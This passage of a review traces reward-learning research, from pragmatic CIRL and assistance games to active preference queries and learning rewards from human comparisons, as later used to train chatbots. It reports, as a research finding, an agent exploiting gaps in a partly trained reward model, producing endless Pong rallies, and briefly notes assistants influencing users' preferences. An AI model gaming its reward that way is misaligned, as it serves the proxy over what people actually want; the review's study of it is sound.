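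Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced CIRL's perfectly rational human with an imperfect one, as in Bayesian IRL. The human is pedagogic, choosing actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot is pragmatic, interpreting those actions as deliberate hints. In a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot switches to soup because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, while a robot running standard IRL carries on with the salad. With four recipes and a fairly reliable human, the pragmatic pair succeeded 97% of the time, against 46% under standard IRL. With a very erratic human, the figures were 29% and 24%.

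Bigger kitchen problems took too long to solve, because the coordinator has to consider every rule that assigns an action to each θ, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of recipes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search. A robot plan specifies how the robot would respond to each human action, so the planner can compute the human's best action directly instead of considering every rule. With three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

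Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot on a screen. Overall, the CIRL robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes, but each person did that task only once with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL robot. However, the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was only an "observer", and this may have influenced both their behaviour and their ratings. Malik and colleagues call the results strong evidence for CIRL in the appendix, but their description of the study as "very preliminary" in the main text is more accurate.

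A pragmatic robot can also infer too much from what people do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. A person who was teaching would have crossed the grass if that were allowed, so the pragmatic robot concludes that it is forbidden. But a person who was just walking might take the pavement even if the grass were allowed. A literal robot, which assumes that nobody is teaching it, would lower its estimate of the chance that the grass is allowed from one in two to one in three.

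Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is always at least as bad as the other. If U is the payoff that the human and the robot share, then

U(teaching human, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pragmatic robot)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. On Ho and colleagues' data, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The literal model fitted about 30% of those people better than the teaching model did. Simulations suggest that this mixture explains only part of the pragmatic robot's poor result, so people must also have departed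 from the model in other ways.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their block-building example, placing a block at the side is the only good move for one shape and one of two equally good moves for another. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability b, seeing the side move raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below a third, the probability stays below a half, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have made the other move, so it builds the right one. This does not refute Milli and Dragan, because their worst case is a person who isn't trying to send a signal, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are concerned with someone who is trying but cannot make the robot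 understand.

### CIRL in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that few people had used them to train AI assistants, because the planning seemed intractable and the approach requires an accurate model of human behaviour. Earlier examples had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan.

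The assistant cut the number of actions a simulated builder needed from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one wrong block, the assistant often removed the others. This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems.

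However, Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human, based on recordings of five people, before training the assistant to respond to it. The simulated person does not plan what to teach. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar approach to language-model agents that must decide when to ask the user a question, and uses a language model to simulate the user. Both keep the assistant uncertain about the goal but return to treating the person as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did.

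*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by Russell, keeps both players and addresses the coordination problem that the 2016 paper set aside. The players learn separately over many rounds. Over time they earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real users will not do.

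*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the "true utility function" that the robot is supposed to estimate does not exist. The paper credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, but warns that an inferred reward may stop applying once the AI system has changed the environment. The original game cannot model this because θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. They prove that there are fundamental limits on what the players can learn if preferences can respond to earlier play, as they would if an assistant influenced what its user wants.

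## Learning from comparisons: the two preference papers of 2017

Demonstrations have to come from someone who can do the task, and often nobody can. A person guiding a robot arm has to control many joints at once, and few drivers could safely show a car how to make an aggressive manoeuvre. Scoring behaviour with numbers is not much easier, since most people couldn't say whether a lane change deserves a 6 or a 7. But they can usually watch two attempts and pick the better one, and a question that asks them to do this is called a preference query.

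Two papers from 2017 used preference queries to learn rewards. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues worked on simulated driving and let the robot design its own questions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of comparisons, an approach that language model developers later adopted.

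### Designing two drives to compare

In the driving work, the reward of a whole trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, w · Φ(ξ), much as in the 2012 teaching study. The features of a drive might include the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other cars. If a person prefers drive A to drive B, then

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

This is the same kind of half-space that a demonstration gave the learner in 2012. But people sometimes pick the wrong drive, especially when the two are close, so the robot makes the weights on the wrong side less probable rather than discarding them. It uses the same multiply-and-rescale update as Bayesian IRL.

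In *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a lecture on human-robot interaction, Zhao (2024) explains the update with six candidate rewards that each start with a probability of 1/6. If the person's answer had a probability of 90% under three of them and 10% under the other three, the update raises the first three to 30% each and lowers the others to about 3% each.

Sadigh and colleagues have the robot construct each pair of drives from scratch. It searches for drives that the car could physically perform, with other vehicles moving around it, and asks about the pair that it expects to remove the most volume from the space of weights. For two options, the expected volume removed is

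1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) is the chance that the person picks A, averaged over the robot's current posterior. If the person does pick A, the total probability before rescaling shrinks to P(A), so the answer has removed 1 − P(A). The expression reaches its maximum of one half when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

Cakmak and Lopes's teacher also removes volume, but it knows the true weights. If they lie in the smaller part of a space split into one quarter and three quarters, the teacher is certain to remove the larger part. The robot doesn't know which part holds the true weights, so the same choice would remove only 37.5% of the space on average, and an even split works better. The 2012 learner also treats every demonstration as correct and never reconsiders the weights it has excluded, whereas in the 2017 method later answers can outweigh a mistaken one.

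In the driving simulator, the new method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not synthesise them. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions needed. In their user study, the method learned similar reward functions for different participants. Perhaps people largely agree about driving, but the features may also have been too coarse to capture individual styles.

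### Why volume removal can favour useless questions

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under volume removal, no question scores higher than one that shows the person the same drive twice. Every candidate reward then predicts a 50% chance of either answer. In the example with six candidates, each probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, and the robot would count half the volume as removed. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would put every candidate back at 1/6, so the robot would learn nothing from the answer.

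The robot rarely asks this question, because its search usually stops at a different pair that scores better only than pairs similar to it. Bıyık and colleagues therefore think volume removal works well because its optimisation problem is difficult. But the method still produces questions that are almost as bad. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To halve the range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could tell apart.

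Their remedy is to choose the question with the greatest information gain:

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the rewards the person might have. For two identical drives, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the candidate rewards clearly favour A and the other half clearly favour B, the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily, and the gain is close to one bit. The calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal.

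In simulations of four tasks, with 100 randomly chosen rewards, information gain learned faster and led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, which did worse than random questions on wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, where they also saw the behaviour each learned reward produced, they preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05).

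The same formula also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot stops once no question would yield more information than its penalty. The 2009 algorithm had no comparable rule. However, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and the method depends on an accurate model of how people choose.

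Even a good comparison yields at most one bit of information, so Palan, Landolfi and colleagues went back to using demonstrations as well. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), their robot forms a first estimate of the reward function from demonstrations, which may be clumsy, and refines it with preference queries. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), argues that the actively chosen comparisons should come after the demonstrations, so that the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

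### Training a neural network on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to get rid of hand-chosen features. Their reward function is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and does, and outputs a number. A second network is the agent's policy. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
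2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The system adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.

To fit the network, the third process needs a formula that turns rewards into choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, then

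P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training changes the network to make the choices people made more probable. Bayesian IRL uses an almost identical formula for a demonstrator's choice of action, with long-term values in place of the clip totals.

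If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single careless answer could distort the network badly. The actual algorithm therefore includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

The main results come from eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, in which the agent never saw the true reward. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from the true reward to equally efficient, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than computed ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. These human results are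 weaker evidence than the rest, because each comes from a single run and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

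People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons took under an hour. In about the same time, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The backflip is an example of behaviour that people can recognise but could neither demonstrate nor easily write down as a reward function.

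Collecting comparisons throughout training turned out to be essential. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the reward, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward network has to be trained on the new kinds of behaviour that the agent discovers, and early clips don't contain them.

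### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues train three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They do this instead of keeping a posterior over reward functions, which would be impractical for a large network. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

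This resembles the 2009 entropy rule. Both methods keep several candidate rewards and measure how much these disagree about the person's response, not about the reward itself. But the 2009 learner can ask about any state, while this system can only ask about things the agent has already done. They also measure disagreement differently. Suppose half of the candidate rewards give one probability that the person will choose A, and the other half give another. For the 2009 rule, "choose A" and "choose B" count as the two actions, and the range of probabilities is divided into ten intervals.

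| Chance of choosing A, in each half | Volume removed | Information gain | 2009 entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits | 1 bit | 0.0025 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits | 1 bit | 0.2025 |

Volume removal scores all three questions equally. The 2009 rule rejects the useless first question, but it scores the second as highly as the third because its score reflects only that the probabilities fall into different intervals. Variance and information gain both strongly favour the third. On this point, the 2009 rule is better than volume removal but worse than variance.

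But a better measure of disagreement did not always improve learning. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, they found that their rule had made performance worse in some tasks. They call the rule "a crude approximation" and would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information. Cohn and colleagues had made much the same argument against the 2009 rule in 2011. Three networks are also very few, and the pairs on which they disagree may be strange or ambiguous clips from which little can be learned about ordinary behaviour.

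Robot learning also has a version closer to the original idea. Zhao describes a robot with several policies that asks an expert to take over in states where the policies disagree about the action. The 2009 algorithm asked for demonstrations on almost the same grounds, but it used them to infer a reward, whereas this robot learns to copy the expert. Active learning researchers were using disagreement among models as a criterion in classification long before 2009, so its appearance in both papers is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

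### From video clips to language models

Zhao describes preference learning as key to training models like ChatGPT. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The original reason for using comparisons still applies, since a reader can often recognise the better of two explanations without being able to write either.

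Comparing two language model answers to the same prompt avoids one difficulty of the 2017 experiments, where the clips usually began in different situations. A person might have had to compare a good recovery from a fall with a mediocre stretch of walking.

A developer can leave out the rule for choosing comparisons and still use the rest of the method. Whether the rule is worth including depends partly on how much each answer costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game required about $25 of computing and about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. A selection rule that halved the number of questions would have saved about $18. They concluded that further savings in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Their estimate does not carry over directly to language models. An expert needs far more than five seconds to compare two long technical answers,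 which makes each question more expensive, but training several large reward models to find the best questions is expensive too.

### What the two papers took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014), who learned rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories in much smaller problems. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort. Their way of asking for feedback closely follows that of Wilson and colleagues (2012), who tested theirs only on simulated answers. They also compare their rule for choosing questions to the one in *Active reward learning* (Daniel and colleagues, 2014). All of these papers came out after 2009, so the active IRL algorithm could have influenced this work indirectly, but the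 dates alone are not evidence that it did.

Christiano and colleagues cite nothing by Lopes, but they do cite Ng and Russell's paper on IRL and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". They write that their work could be seen as an instance of the CIRL game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The set-up fits that description, but their agent does not behave as a CIRL agent is meant to. It treats the average of its three reward estimates as the true reward and uses its uncertainty only to choose which clips to show. It also does not allow for the possibility that the person is trying to teach it.

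Christiano and colleagues cite the CIRL paper, which discusses Cakmak and Lopes's 2012 teaching study. In the 2017 method, the system selects the clips and the person only judges them, so the method lacks the 2012 study's central idea of a teacher who selects what to show.

Sadigh and colleagues say that they build on label ranking, the branch of machine learning that puts options in order. Their method has more in common with the 2012 study, because both use linear rewards and half-spaces and choose examples by the volume they remove. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the driving paper, had already co-written an account of the 2012 method in the CIRL paper, so the team could have borrowed from it. But volume removal also had other sources. Bıyık and colleagues list a 2011 paper by Golovin and Krause, on the theory of greedy choice, among the works that use it. They also cite Cakmak, but for a different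 2012 paper, written with Thomaz, about robots that ask good questions.

In their 2017 papers, Sadigh and colleagues aimed to learn efficiently how a person would like a robot or car to behave. Christiano and colleagues shared that aim, but also connected their work to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They said that communicating human objectives to such systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. The two lines of work soon became connected. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a follow-up to the driving work, cites both papers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, helped fund the 2019 study of easy questions.
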